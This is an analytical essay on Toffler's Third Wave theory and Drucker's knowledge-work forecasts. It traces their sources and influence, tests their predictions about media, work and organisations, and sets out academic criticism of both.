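# Toffler's Third Wave and Drucker's Knowledge Work as Forecasts of the Information Age

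## Toffler, Drucker and the idea of an information age

The information age is the period, beginning around the mid-twentieth century, in which, on the usual account, handling information overtook making goods as the main business of rich economies. Many writers announced the change while it was still hard to see. Peter Drucker (1909–2005), an Austrian-born American writer on management, and Alvin Toffler (1928–2016), an American journalist who worked with his wife, Heidi Toffler (1929–2019), were two of the most widely read. In books published between 1959 and 1993, they forecast that knowledge would replace land, labour and machinery as the main source of wealth, and that firms, jobs, homes and the media would change as a result.

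### The authors and their books

Drucker grew up in Vienna, in a household where the economists Joseph Schumpeter, Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises were guests. He took a doctorate in law at Frankfurt, left Germany for London when the Nazis came to power in 1933, and moved to the United States in 1937. He became a management writer through a two-year study of General Motors, which gave him access in 1943. He sat in on board meetings, interviewed employees, and turned the material into *Concept of the Corporation* (1946). From 1950 he taught management, first at New York University and then at Claremont in California, and also advised large companies. In such organizations he kept meeting employees who knew more about their subject than their managers did, and his forecasts start from that difficulty.

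Four of Drucker's works matter most here. In *Landmarks of Tomorrow* (1959), he wrote about organising highly educated people for joint work, but this was one theme among many. The book also covered the end of Descartes's mechanical world-picture, the decline of government and the collapse of Eastern culture. Later readers remember the theme that proved right, and any praise of the book as prophecy should take account of that. *The Age of Discontinuity* (1969) put knowledge at the centre of the economy. "The Coming of the New Organization" (*Harvard Business Review*, January–February 1988) described the flat firm of specialists that Drucker expected to replace the corporate hierarchy. He went furthest in *Post-Capitalist Society* (1993), where he argued that knowledge had already displaced capital as the basic resource. Most bibliographies date the first two books to 1959 and 1969, but Hofstra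 University's *The Works of Peter Drucker* gives 1957 and 1968.

Toffler worked in factories before he wrote about the information age. He studied English at New York University, where he met Heidi Farrell as she was starting graduate work in linguistics. They married in 1950. Both were radicals at the time, and they moved to Cleveland and spent five years in manual jobs. He worked as a millwright and welder, and she worked in an aluminium foundry, where she became a union shop steward. He then reported from Washington and wrote a labour column for *Fortune*. After he left the magazine in 1962, IBM hired him to write a paper on the social and organisational effects of computers, which introduced him to some of the first researchers in artificial intelligence.

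*Future Shock* (1970), about what happens to people when change comes too fast for them, made the Tofflers famous. According to Gewirtz's *The Futurists of Beijing* (2019), it has more than five million copies in print and had a television version narrated by Orson Welles. *The Third Wave* (1980) set out a theory of history in three waves of change: agricultural, industrial and information-based. *Powershift* (1990) dealt with knowledge as a source of power. In its preface, Toffler dated the whole transition from the mid-1950s to about 2025, a period that has now ended. "Toffler" is shorthand for both Alvin and Heidi, who researched and argued through these three books together, although only Alvin's name was on the covers. Heidi's name was added in 1993, on *War and Anti-War*.

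### Contemporaries, and a disputed phrase

The economist Fritz Machlup (1902–1983) also contributed to the idea of an information age by measuring the production of knowledge. Machlup had studied in Vienna under Mises and Hayek, who were both visitors to Drucker's parents, and emigrated to the United States in 1933. His *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962) grew out of five lectures from 1959 and 1960. Godin (2008), in *The Knowledge Economy*, explains that Machlup defined knowledge broadly, as "anything that is known by somebody". Producing knowledge included passing it on, so he counted schools, books, radio and television, and secretaries as well as researchers. On that definition, he estimated that the knowledge economy made up 29% of American national product in 1958. In *The Age of Discontinuity*, Drucker adopted Machlup's term "knowledge industries"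 along with his statistical evidence, which Drucker could not have obtained from his own observations of companies.

Godin traces part of Machlup's thinking to Hayek, who had argued that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among individuals and that nobody holds all of it. This influence on Machlup is well documented. Drucker's firm of specialists, each of whom knows something the boss does not, looks like the same idea applied within a company, so it is plausible that Hayek influenced him too, though this is a guess.

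The sociologist Daniel Bell developed the academic version of the argument. He had circulated essays on "post-industrial society" in the 1960s, before his book *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), and argued that services would overtake goods, professional and technical workers would become the leading group, and theoretical knowledge would drive innovation and policy. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler rejected the term "post-industrial", along with his own earlier "super-industrial", as inadequate to the scale of the change. *The Emergence and Diffusion of the Concept of Knowledge Work*, a citation analysis of 273 journal articles from 1974 to 2003, identifies Bell's book and Drucker's *The Age of Discontinuity* as the main influences on the scholarly discussion up to 1992.

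Yoneji Masuda, a Japanese planner, offered a programme more than a theory. He had helped to draft a national plan for an "information society" in 1972, and his book *The Information Society as Post-Industrial Society* came out in 1980, the same year as *The Third Wave*. The book is therefore a parallel to Toffler's forecast rather than a source for it, but it is good evidence that the general idea was circulating in both Japan and the United States.

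Accounts of the origin of "knowledge worker" conflict. Drucker gave his own in an essay for *The Economist* of 3 November 2001, the issue that The Wilson Quarterly's *Over the Hill* cites. In the text that survives as CFO's *The Next Society*, he dates the vocabulary to around 1960 and says that Machlup coined "knowledge industries" and that he independently coined "knowledge work" and "knowledge worker". Secondary accounts variously trace "knowledge worker" to his books of 1954, 1959 and 1966, and Mind Tools, a management-training site, dates it to the 1980s.

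The latest of these dates are certainly wrong as first uses. Shapiro (2024), in *Thinking class / Cognitive class / Knowledge class*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that the Oxford English Dictionary dates "knowledge worker" back to 1962. A day later, O'Toole (2024), in *Antedating of "Knowledge Worker"*, reported a 1949 master's thesis at Boston University in which Mary Agnes Finn repeatedly wrote of "organized knowledge workers". O'Toole thinks Finn meant much the same thing. That is possible, but the words could also mean people who work with organised knowledge, a slightly different idea. It seems fairest to say that "knowledge work" goes back to Drucker's *Landmarks of Tomorrow*, and that he did more than anyone to spread "knowledge worker" but may well not have been the first to write it.

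### Computing when they wrote

How much foresight these works showed depends on what a well-informed person could already see when each was written. Computers changed a good deal between the first work and the last.

| Year | Work | Computing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | *Landmarks of Tomorrow* (Drucker) | Mainframes in rooms of their own, running jobs in batches, often from punched cards |
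| 1969 | *The Age of Discontinuity* (Drucker) | Mainframes with time-sharing; first links of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet |
| 1970 | *Future Shock* (Toffler) | Much the same; Intel's first microprocessor went on sale the next year |
| 1980 | *The Third Wave* (Toffler) | Apple II and its rivals three years old; IBM's personal computer a year away |
| 1988 | "The Coming of the New Organization" (Drucker) | Personal computers common in offices; electronic mail inside many large firms; no web |
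| 1990 | *Powershift* (Toffler) | Internet mostly academic and governmental; Tim Berners-Lee writing the first web browser |
| 1993 | *Post-Capitalist Society* (Drucker) | Mosaic, the browser that popularised the web, came out the same year |

Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. A mainframe of the late 1960s was too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so engineers had it switch rapidly among users, whose terminals could be miles away and connected by telephone line. Each user seemed to have the machine to themselves. This made it easy to imagine computing as a utility like electricity, and many people did. In 1969, however, no computer that a household might own was yet on sale.

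The personal computer, electronic mail and cable television all existed by 1980, when Toffler published *The Third Wave*, although popular accounts credit him with foreseeing them. Engineers had been sending mail over the ARPANET since the early 1970s, cable systems dated from the late 1940s, and an American with an Apple II and a modem could already pay by the hour for news and messages from CompuServe. But Toffler could not have known from the products on sale how widely these technologies would spread. As late as 1984, only about 8% of American households had a computer. The forecast worth testing is therefore that such devices would become ordinary, and that offices, families and broadcasters would reorganise around them.

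In 1959 Drucker had almost no technology to extrapolate from, and his argument hardly needed any because it rested on the growing number of people with advanced schooling. When he wrote in 1988, he had a great deal of technology to extrapolate from.

### Readers with power

Some readers of these books were in a position to act on them. Newt Gingrich, who had known the Tofflers since the 1970s, urged members of Congress to read their work when he became Speaker of the House in 1995. Ted Turner said that Toffler's forecast of the decline of the three big American networks inspired him to found CNN, but he cannot have taken the idea from *The Third Wave* because he announced the channel in 1979, before the book was published.

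The best-documented case is China. The Tofflers lectured in Beijing and Shanghai in January 1983, and that March a Beijing publisher printed 3,000 copies of *The Third Wave* for internal circulation, with its critical references to Marx removed. According to Gewirtz, as many as a million copies may eventually have been printed. On 9 October 1983 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, cited the book in a speech to officials at the State Council, for the idea that developing countries might take "an entirely new route" to technological strength. Gewirtz, working from Toffler's papers and leaked Chinese documents, argues that this reading contributed to the 863 Program, the large state research programme of 1986 that official histories credit to Deng Xiaoping.

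A forecast is harder to score when a government has read it and spent money to bring it about, because the forecast then helped cause the outcome it predicted.

### Three tests

People who call Toffler or Drucker right or wrong tend to conflate three questions: whether things changed in the direction he predicted, whether the size and date of the change matched his forecast, and whether it happened for the reason he gave. A forecast can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

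According to Drucker's figures in *The Next Society*, for example, American manufacturing's share of both national output and employment roughly halved between 1960 and 1999, to around 15%, while the physical quantity of goods it produced doubled or tripled. A forecaster in 1960 might have predicted that computers would shrink manufacturing's share of American jobs.

The forecaster would be right about the direction. That deserves some credit, but not much if the trend was already downward, because anyone could have made the same forecast by extending it.

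The size and date of a change are harder to forecast than its direction. A forecast that manufacturing's share of jobs will shrink gives no date by which it can fail. A forecast that the share would fall by half before 2000 gives one and would have been excellent, while a forecast that it would fall by nine-tenths before 1980 would have been terrible, despite getting the direction right. Toffler and Drucker both gave some numbers and deadlines, but they also made many claims that have neither.

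Drucker attributed most of the rise in factory productivity to new ideas about how to organise production, not to computers. His favourite illustration was a Toyota plant that had replaced an automated, computerised paint-drying line with half a dozen hairdryers from a supermarket. If he was right, the imaginary forecaster reached a true conclusion from a false theory, and nobody should rely on that theory to forecast the next forty years.

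## Toffler's theory of three waves

In *The Third Wave*, Toffler (1980) derived his forecasts about television, factories, homes and companies from an explanation of why industrial society developed as it did. If mass production created the need for fixed hours, big offices and national newspapers, then the end of mass production should weaken that need.

### What a wave is

In Toffler's theory, a wave is a change in the whole way of life that spreads from place to place at its own speed. He dates the start of the First Wave, agriculture, to about 8000 BC. The Second Wave, industry, began in Europe between 1650 and 1750. The Third Wave began in the United States in the decade from about 1955, when white-collar and service workers first outnumbered blue-collar workers and the computer, the passenger jet and the contraceptive pill came into wide use. The First Wave took thousands of years and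 the Second took three hundred, but Toffler expected the Third to finish "in a few decades".

Waves overlap because each is still spreading when the next one starts, so two or three can affect one country at once. In 1980, farming had yet to reach a few peoples in South America and Papua New Guinea, many farming countries were building steel mills, and the United States was already moving beyond heavy industry.

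The parts of each civilisation fit one another. Toffler calls energy, production and distribution the "techno-sphere", families, schools and organisations the "socio-sphere", and the channels of communication the "info-sphere". These are his main contrasts:

| | First Wave | Second Wave | Third Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Muscle, wood, wind and water | Coal, oil and gas | A mix, mostly renewable |
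| Production | By hand, mainly for the household | Long runs of identical goods for sale | Short runs and one-off goods, with the customer taking part |
| Family | Several generations under one roof | Parents and children | Many forms, with no standard one |
| Communication | Face to face, with messengers for the powerful | Post, telephone and mass media | Computers and many small media |

### Politics as a collision

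Each wave meets resistance because people with land, jobs or authority under the old order stand to lose by the new one. Toffler interprets the American Civil War as a fight between farming and industrial interests for control of a continent. He argues that the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and the Russian Revolution of 1917 settled the same conflict in Japan and Russia, and he describes Lenin as primarily an industrialiser and only secondarily a communist.

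Toffler argues that by 1980 the main conflict in rich countries was a "super-struggle" between people with a stake in industrial institutions and people building their replacements. The established parties were all on the industrial side, since they disagreed only about who should benefit from the existing system. This would explain some odd alliances of the 1970s, such as unions and employers joining forces against environmentalists. It would also explain why politics had become so hard to follow. When no wave is clearly dominant, nobody can tell which future to organise around, whereas in nineteenth-century Europe most people could see that industry was winning, and parties took positions for or against it.

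The American Civil War is a poor example of a clash between First and Second Wave societies, even by Toffler's own definitions. In a First Wave economy most people consume what they produce, but Southern planters used enslaved workers to grow cotton for sale to mills in New England and Lancashire. They depended on the market as much as factory owners did. Midwestern farmers also fought for the Union, which Toffler identifies with industry. Toffler treats slavery as a smaller issue than industrialisation, although several seceding states named it as their reason for leaving.

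### Six rules of industrial life

Toffler traces most of industrial society to the separation of producers from consumers. Before industry, most families ate what they grew and wore what they made. He cites the historian Fernand Braudel's estimate that 60 or 70% of what the Mediterranean region produced in the sixteenth century never reached a market. Factories make goods for strangers, so some network has to connect producers with consumers. He calls any such network a market, including the Soviet planning system, so he expects capitalist and communist countries to look alike. He thinks six principles follow wherever people produce mainly for exchange.

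Standardisation comes from the factory, which makes goods cheaply by repeating the same operations. Theodore Vail, who built up AT&T, wanted an identical telephone in every American home. Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", looked for the one best way to do each job. Computers weaken the case for standardisation because a computer-controlled machine can switch products when it receives new instructions. Toffler's best example is a computer-guided laser that cuts cloth for one garment at a time, faster and more cheaply than a worker with an electric knife can cut a stack of identical ones.

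Maximisation, the belief that bigger is more efficient, has the same origin. Long production runs lowered the cost of each unit, and managers applied the same reasoning outside the factory. By 1960 the fifty largest American industrial companies employed an average of 80,000 people each. If short runs become cheap, size loses its advantage. The president of an Australian car company told Toffler that he would never again put 7,000 workers under one roof, and would build units of three or four hundred instead.

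This argument is only half right. A programmable machine removes the cost of switching between products, but large firms also save by spreading the cost of research, design and advertising over more sales. Those savings are greatest for information. A program that costs millions to write costs almost nothing to copy, so cheap computing gives software companies a strong reason to grow.

Factories synchronised work because expensive machines wasted money when idle, and one late worker on an assembly line held up everyone further down. They therefore needed punctual people, and schools trained them with bells. Toffler thinks computers remove this need because they can keep track of thousands of individual timetables and let people exchange messages without being at their desks at the same time. His main evidence is flexitime, which by 1977 covered a quarter of the West German workforce. By his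 own account, however, flexitime began for other reasons. The economist Christel Kammerer proposed it in 1965 to bring more mothers into paid work, and the aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm tried it because staff were arriving worn out by rush-hour traffic.

Industry also concentrated energy, people and money. It relied on coal and oil, which come from particular deposits, and it gathered workers into factories and cities. Toffler sees the same concentration in the prisons, asylums and schools of the early nineteenth century, and in ownership, since three companies made 94% of American cars by the mid-1960s. He expects dispersal for two reasons. One is a move to sun, wind and other energy sources available in many more places. The other is cheap telecommunication. Satellites had made the cost of sending a signal almost independent of distance, which gives people who work with information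 less reason to sit near one another.

Centralisation is the hardest case for Toffler's theory. Managers of the early American railways had staff send daily reports on cars, loads and repairs up a chain of command to a general superintendent, who sent orders back down. Better information made central control possible. Toffler nevertheless expects computers to disperse control. He argues that as products, regions and workforces become less alike, the centre faces more kinds of decision than it can handle and has to pass them down. Esmark, a conglomerate with businesses from food to insurance, split itself into 1,000 profit centres because its chairman found the whole unwieldy, but it kept its financial controls at headquarters. Toffler's argument works only if variety grows faster than the centre's ability to process information, and he offers no measure of either.

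Toffler is least convincing on specialisation. Industry needed it because dividing a job raises output. Adam Smith described ten pin-makers who together produced 48,000 pins a day, when one man working alone might have made twenty at most. Toffler expects easy access to information to let ordinary people do some of what experts used to do for them. In 1978, for example, the appliance maker Whirlpool took 150,000 calls on a free telephone line whose advisers talked customers through problems with their own machines. But he uses the growing number of occupations as evidence of both industrial specialisation and Third Wave variety. He cites the 20,000 occupations that the US Department of Labor listed in 1977 for the first, and in another chapter cites a psychologist's list of 68 new ones, from sex therapist to consumer advocate, for the second.

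### The forecasts

Demassification is Toffler's word for the breakup of mass production, mass media and mass institutions into many smaller and more varied ones. In his account, industrial firms needed to tell millions of people the same thing quickly. The post was too slow and a telephone call reached one person at a time, so newspapers, radio and television did this instead. Then cheap printing, cable, video recorders and satellites lowered the cost of reaching a small audience. In Columbus, Ohio, he visited a cable system that offered thirty channels, compared with four broadcast stations. He expected audiences to fragment and their opinions to diverge, because people who watched different programmes would no longer share a picture of the world.

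Customised production applies the same idea to goods. First, manufacturers mass-produce parts and combine them in many ways, as car makers already did in 1980. Later, the customer sends measurements or a design straight to the factory's computer, which controls the making of a single item. In *Future Speak*, an interview from about 1999, Heidi Toffler told Smith that this was economical because computer-aided design and manufacturing had brought the extra cost of a one-off variation close to zero.

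Toffler expected the home to become a main place of paid work, which he called the electronic cottage, because what workers handled was changing. At a Western Electric plant in Illinois, production workers had outnumbered white-collar and technical staff by three to one. After the plant switched from electromechanical to electronic equipment, the two groups were equal in number, and a manager told Toffler that 600 or 700 of the plant's 2,000 workers could already do their jobs from home. Toffler saw cost as the motive for the move, reasoning that commuting was getting more expensive and telecommunication cheaper, so telecommunication must at some point become the cheaper of the two.

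Toffler relied on figures from Jack Nilles, whose team studied 2,048 insurance employees in Los Angeles who travelled an average of 21.4 miles a day to and from work. Nilles calculated that commuting by car used at least 29 times as much energy as telecommuting. But his team had assumed that staff would move to neighbourhood offices, not work from home. The comparison also leaves out whatever an employer loses when people stop meeting. Toffler concedes that some jobs need a great deal of face-to-face contact, but he never estimates what it is worth, so the two curves cannot be used to determine where people will work.

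A prosumer is someone who produces goods or services for their own use. Most people were prosumers before industrialization, and Toffler expects the role to return, partly because of prices. When machines make goods cheaper, services that still take an hour of someone's time become relatively more expensive. A plumber's $20 visit costs as much as one pocket calculator at first, and as much as several once calculators get cheaper, so more people fix their own pipes. Toffler calls this the Law of Relative Inefficiency. Economists call it Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

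Companies push in the same direction by handing work to their customers. Self-service went from 8% of American petrol stations in 1974 to nearly half in 1977. But self-service doesn't support Toffler's larger conclusion that the market will matter less in people's lives, because drivers who fill their own tanks still buy the petrol and only take over the attendant's job. Building one's own kitchen does support it, because it replaces a purchase with one's own labour.

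Toffler carried over from *Future Shock* his forecast of adhocracy, an organisation of temporary project teams. Together, the six industrial principles produce a large, permanent bureaucracy that is run from the top and good at making the same decision repeatedly. When products and markets keep changing, fewer decisions repeat, and a firm does better to assemble the people each problem needs and then disband them. By 1980 many companies had built this into a formal structure called the matrix, in which an engineer reports both to a department head and to the leader of the current project. Toffler also expected organisations to become flatter, but the matrix alone does not flatten them, since it adds a project leader without removing the department head.

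### From *Future Shock* to *Powershift*

Toffler's three main books share many of these forecasts but give different reasons for them. *Future Shock* attributes them to the speed of change. Toffler drew on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to events such as divorce or a new job and found more illness among people with high scores. He argued that a whole society could also suffer from too much change. His remedies, as Slaughter (2001) lists them, included counselling, "personal stability zones", the taming of technology, and schools that prepared children for the future.

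In *The Third Wave*, Toffler turned to where the change was heading. He describes *Future Shock* as a study of process and the later book as a study of structure, and he now worries as much about changing too slowly as about changing too fast. In *Nič, len zmena*, a *Times Literary Supplement* review reprinted in Slovak and English, Naughton (1980) thought the two positions diverged and that Toffler did not seem to mind. They are compatible, since people can suffer both from rapid change and from institutions that fail to keep up with it. For the forecasts, it matters more that acceleration has no direction. It would disrupt a society moving towards giant corporations as much as one moving away from them. To forecast small production units and varied media, Toffler needed a theory of what was changing as well as how fast.

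Toffler's theory depended on energy at least as much as on information. He gives two reasons why industrial civilisation cannot carry on as normal, and neither involves computers: the biosphere will not tolerate more damage, and societies can no longer rely on fossil fuel. Coal, oil and gas still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, so the information economy has grown using the Second Wave's energy sources instead of replacing them.

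In *Powershift*, Toffler put knowledge at the centre of his theory. He argued that violence can only punish and money can punish or reward, but knowledge can do both and also persuade. He considered it the most democratic source of power, because the weak and the poor can acquire it too. He also argued that it can replace other resources, because a firm that knows more needs less material, labour, stock and time. By 1995, in a passage of *Creating a New Civilization* archived by Elon University, the Tofflers had called electronic networks the essential infrastructure of the Third Wave economy. This version suits an information age better, but it differs from Toffler's 1980 theory, so evidence for it does not show that industrial society declined for the reasons he gave then.

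### One cause or many

Toffler agrees with the obvious objection to the wave model, that no single technology could explain changes in families, politics and firms together. He writes that technology, ideas, class struggle, ecology and population all shape history, and that none of them determines the rest. He emphasises the split between producer and consumer because few other forces had such traceable consequences. He also thinks it naive to blame computers alone for pressure on jobs. Of seven countries studied between 1963 and 1973, Japan invested the most in new technology, as a share of value added, and had the fastest growth in employment.

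Toffler often explains an institution by saying that industry needed it, without explaining how the need produced the institution. Sometimes he does describe the process. In his account of the symphony orchestra, concert promoters added seats to sell more tickets, the bigger halls needed louder music, and louder music needed more players.

Toffler's argument about the family is weaker. He says that factories needed workers who could move, so large households of several generations shrank to parents and children. Historians had already undermined this claim when he wrote. In *Household and Family in Past Time* (1972), Peter Laslett showed that English households had averaged fewer than five people since the sixteenth century, well before factories.

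The Third Wave has the same problem. Toffler presents cable television, flexitime, cults, the decline of the nuclear family and Quebec separatism as parts of one transformation, but much of his evidence is that they happened at about the same time. The contraceptive pill and women's wages could have changed the family without computers. If cheap information caused all these changes, they should appear first, and go furthest, in the places and trades that computerised earliest. Toffler does not check whether they do, and takes examples from wherever he finds them. Naughton complained that he confused illustration with proof and avoided anything that might refute him.

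### What could count against a wave

Because Toffler's waves are always partly complete, his theory can accommodate almost any observation. When he finds standardisation increasing, he can explain it in two ways. It may be a late stage of Second Wave industrialisation, as with the American hardback publishers who were only then discovering mass marketing, or it may be resistance to the Third Wave, as with the back-to-basics movement in American schools. He can therefore treat variety as evidence that the Third Wave is arriving without treating uniformity as evidence against it.

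The starting date of Toffler's Third Wave is also unclear. He places it in the decade when white-collar and service workers came to outnumber blue-collar workers. Yet later in the book he calls the growth of white-collar work a last surge of the Second Wave, because most offices ran like factories.

Still, the theory can be tested in some ways. By Toffler's own rough gauge, Second Wave timekeeping still prevails in a city if its traffic all flows one way in the morning and back in the evening. He also said how long the transition would take. And if he is right, bigness and uniformity should survive mainly in older industries, such as textiles and cigarettes, and fade in newer ones. A new, dominant and highly centralised computing or media company would be hard to explain as a leftover from the factory age, and enough such companies would be strong evidence against his theory.

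### The sociologists' case, and Toffler's replies

Academic critics accused writers like Toffler of technological determinism, the view that inventions change society by their own force and people can only adapt. Kling (1991), in *Alvin Toffler and Technological Utopianism*, called *The Third Wave* a technologically utopian treatise whose assumptions undermined social realism. A reviewer in Times Higher Education criticised fashionable talk of the information society in general for treating the social impact of technology as simple cause and effect and leaving out social and economic structures. Naughton noted that Marxists would recognise the pattern of society continually adapting to new forces of production. Toffler had been a Marxist until his early twenties.

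Others objected that Toffler exaggerated the break with industrial capitalism. The British sociologist Frank Webster, in *Theories of the Information Society*, asked how much more information a society must handle before it becomes a different kind of society. An increase in the number of computers and office workers cannot show that the economy now runs on new principles. Webster and Robins (1989), in *Towards a cultural history of the Information Society*, traced the information revolution back to Taylor, whose methods transferred knowledge from workers to managers. If they are right, computers may extend the factory regime that Toffler expected them to end.

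Krishan Kumar had made a similar argument in *Prophecy and Progress* (1978), where he said that the supposedly new features of post-industrial society continued trends within industrialism. Boris Frankel was more concerned with power in *The Post-Industrial Utopians* (1987). A society of small firms, home workers and prosumers would take much from large corporations and central governments, and Frankel asked what political force could make them give it up.

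The most damaging of these objections is that Toffler exaggerates the break between the second and third waves. He answers Marxists by arguing that industrialism matters more than capitalism, because Soviet factories had the same hierarchies, division of labour and emphasis on large scale as American ones. That was a good reply in 1980, but it does not answer Webster's objection, because a company can customise its products, loosen its hours and redraw its organisation chart while the same shareholders employ the same people for profit.

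*The Global Information Society* describes Ian Miles's position, which falls between the two camps. Miles held that many information societies are possible and that a country's interests and institutions help determine which one it gets. This fits the mixed fortunes of Toffler's examples better than a single wave does, but it provides much less of a forecast.

Toffler anticipated some of the criticism. He writes in his introduction that the book is not an objective forecast and that nobody can know the future. He adds that readers should discount the word "will" and that even a powerful metaphor gives only partial truth. Later he denies that the outcome is inevitable. He told Smith that projecting trends is the weakest way to find out what could happen, because trends stop and even reverse.

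These disclaimers are narrower than they seem, because they mainly concern whether the transition will be peaceful and its result humane. Toffler seldom doubts the direction of change. He writes, for example, that the new civilisation "must (and will)" draw on a great variety of energy sources. By contrast, he uses "if", "could" and "might" on almost every page about the electronic cottage, which Smith lists among the Tofflers' successful predictions. That prediction therefore deserves less credit if it is judged right, or blame if it is judged wrong, than a forecast he made without conditions.

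## Drucker's theory of knowledge work and the information-based organisation

Drucker set out to explain less than Toffler did, and wrote little about families or television. He started from one change, the growing number of people paid for what they know, and worked out how organisations must change to make use of them. In 1988 he used this theory to forecast how far large companies would cut their management over the next twenty years, but the precise figures he gave turned out to be wrong.

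### Fifty years of continuity

Drucker (1967), in *The manager and the moron*, argued from the figures that economic change since 1913 had been slow, although most people in the 1960s thought they were living through rapid change. By his account, an economist who in 1913 extended the trend lines of the advanced countries to 1966 would have been right about all of them except the Soviet Union, which had frozen its farm technology and kept too many people on the land. No new country had joined the industrial group in that time, unless one counted "satellite economies" such as Canada and Australia. In the fifty years before 1913, by contrast, the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain, and Russia and Japan had industrialised.

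The industries behind the growth were old too. World steel capacity had grown fivefold since 1913, but 99% of it used technology that was already antiquated in 1913. Farm productivity was rising twice as fast as manufacturing productivity, yet the average American farmer of 1967 worked much as the best farmers had in 1913, apart from using hybrid seed. Plastics was the only large industry with a new technology. Companies still used computers mainly for clerical work, and Drucker reckoned that removing every new technology from the civilian economy would change the figures by a percentage point or two.

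His claim about trend lines is right for the United States and wrong for Japan. On the economist Angus Maddison's later estimates, extending the American growth rate of 1870–1913 to 1966 predicts output per head almost correctly. The same calculation for Japan gives less than half the actual figure. When Drucker wrote, Japan had been growing at close to 10% a year for a decade, which is hard to reconcile with an old trend line.

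Drucker expected the continuity to end because the old industries could add little more growth. Farming had become such a small part of rich economies that even tripling its productivity would barely raise total output. Steel had lost a fifth of its pre-war markets to concrete, plastic and other materials. Further growth would need new industries, and he thought it would also draw on knowledge, a form of capital that the sleeping economist would not have found in the figures.

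As late as the mid-1940s, General Motors hid the doctorate of Albert Bradley, one of its three top executives, because respectable managers were expected to have started work at fourteen. By 1967 companies were boasting about their PhDs. Drucker estimated that society invested about $100,000 in a good business-school graduate, and said that knowledge workers already accounted for more than half the labour costs of almost every business he knew. But neither productivity nor profit margins had improved much in response. Drucker concluded that companies did not know how to manage knowledge workers, though his evidence also fits the view that they were hiring people they did not need.

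### The four discontinuities

Drucker used "discontinuity" to mean a break in underlying trends that makes extrapolation from the past misleading. In *The Age of Discontinuity*, he described four. New technologies would create major new industries, and *The Drucker Lectures* includes "information systems" among those he named. A single world economy was replacing an international economy of separate trading nations, but it did not yet have its own policy, theory or institutions. Society had come to depend on many large institutions, such as companies, universities and government agencies, and this raised political and moral questions that older theories of the state did not answer. Finally, mass education had made knowledge the central resource of the economy.

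Drucker's ideas about industries and institutions also depend largely on knowledge. He called the new industries "knowledge technologies" because they grow out of formal learning more than craft experience. A specialist in tax law or metallurgy produces little alone, so a society with many specialists needs organisations to combine their work. His ideas about the world economy are less closely tied to knowledge.

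"Discontinuity" is a strong word for changes as slow as these. Drucker's biographer, Jack Beatty, remarked that the book "all but ignores" the student protests, the civil rights movement and Vietnam, because Drucker was looking for underlying trends. Mass education was one such trend, but it had been growing for decades. The share of Americans in white-collar jobs had also been rising since well before 1913. A forecaster could have extended that trend and expected many more office and professional workers by 1990, without assuming any break.

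Drucker later defended the word "discontinuity". He argued that the great majority of people had worked with their hands throughout history, and that this was still true in 1913 even in the most advanced country, so the shift to knowledge work was "a true discontinuity". That places the break in the same fifty years that he had called unusually continuous. The two claims are compatible because he saw continuity in what economies produced and a change in who did the work. But the number of knowledge workers can rise smoothly, so the break has to lie in the consequences of that rise. The methods for managing these workers could stop working as their number grew, but Drucker needed a separate argument to show that they would.

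### Why knowledge workers have to direct themselves

Drucker's argument begins with an unusual definition of knowledge. In passages from his 1969 and 1973 books, collected by Nickols (2016) in *Drucker's Dictums*, Drucker says that a book contains only information, which becomes knowledge when someone uses it to do something. By this definition, a knowledge worker is closer to an engineer than to an intellectual.

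Taylor's scientific management showed how to make manual work productive. An analyst breaks a job into motions, removes the unnecessary ones and puts the rest in a better order. Drucker (1999), in *Knowledge-Worker Productivity*, admired the method and credited it with a fifty-fold rise in manual productivity, at 3% a year. But growth of 3% a year from Taylor's first studies in the early 1880s comes to only about thirty-fold.

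Drucker thought that knowledge work had to begin with deciding what the task was, and that only the workers could decide this. Taylor could begin with how to do a job because he already knew what the job was. On a car assembly line, the chassis arrives on one line and the wheel on another, and the worker puts the wheel on. In knowledge work, the task "does not program the worker", as Drucker put it. A nurse has to choose between sitting with a patient and filling in forms, and an engineer between designing and attending a meeting.

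The results of knowledge work are also harder to see. A shoemaker can judge his work by looking at the shoe, but a market researcher's report has value only if a designer uses it, so nobody can judge the report without working backwards from the finished product. Knowledge workers therefore need feedback on what became of their work. Drucker thought the feedback had to go to the workers because they are the ones who can change how they work.

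A knowledge worker's boss usually comes from a different discipline and cannot tell the worker how to do the job. An employer who pays for a chemist's judgement and then dictates the chemist's decisions wastes the money. Drucker nevertheless wrote in 1969 that knowledge workers need a boss to be productive, as someone who plans, integrates and measures the work of different specialists. In later writing excerpted in New Learning Online's *Peter Drucker on the New Knowledge Manager*, he defined a manager as someone responsible for "the application and performance of knowledge".

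It is less clear that workers can define their own task. When one hospital asked its nurses what their task was, some said caring for patients and others said satisfying the physicians. They agreed only about the chores that got in the way. Drucker tells this story to support asking workers what their task is, but it also suggests that someone above them may have to decide.

Drucker never settled who counts as a knowledge worker. He included the file clerk in 1967, grouped clerical workers with manual workers in 1988 as the people whom knowledge workers were displacing, and included the file clerk again in 1999. His theory fits an engineer much better than a clerk, whose supervisor has probably done the same job and can easily explain it. The argument about bosses is therefore more convincing under a narrow definition, which also makes knowledge workers less numerous. It is somewhat misleading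 to use the narrow definition for the argument and the broad one for the count.

### Managers as relays

In *The Coming of the New Organization*, Drucker (1988) applied this theory to large companies. He argued that they would have to change because knowledge workers resist command, companies must innovate and, above all, information technology requires it.

The change begins when a company asks what it needs to know, instead of using computers to process its usual figures faster. Drucker defined information as "data endowed with relevance and purpose". His example is a decision to invest in new equipment, which requires six analyses, including the expected return, the payback period and the cost of failure. Doing them all once took years of clerical labour, but a spreadsheet reduced this to a few hours, so managers could compare the assumptions behind an investment instead of trusting one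 number.

Next, the company discovers that many of its managers neither decide nor lead, but only pass reports up and orders down. Drucker called them relays, "human boosters for the faint, unfocused signals" that count as communication in a traditional company. One of America's largest defence contractors discovered this when it asked what information its top managers needed, where it came from and how it reached them. Perhaps 6 of its 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked these questions before. Drucker had already argued in 1967 that whole levels of management served as "standby transmission facilities" for breakdowns in the flow of information.

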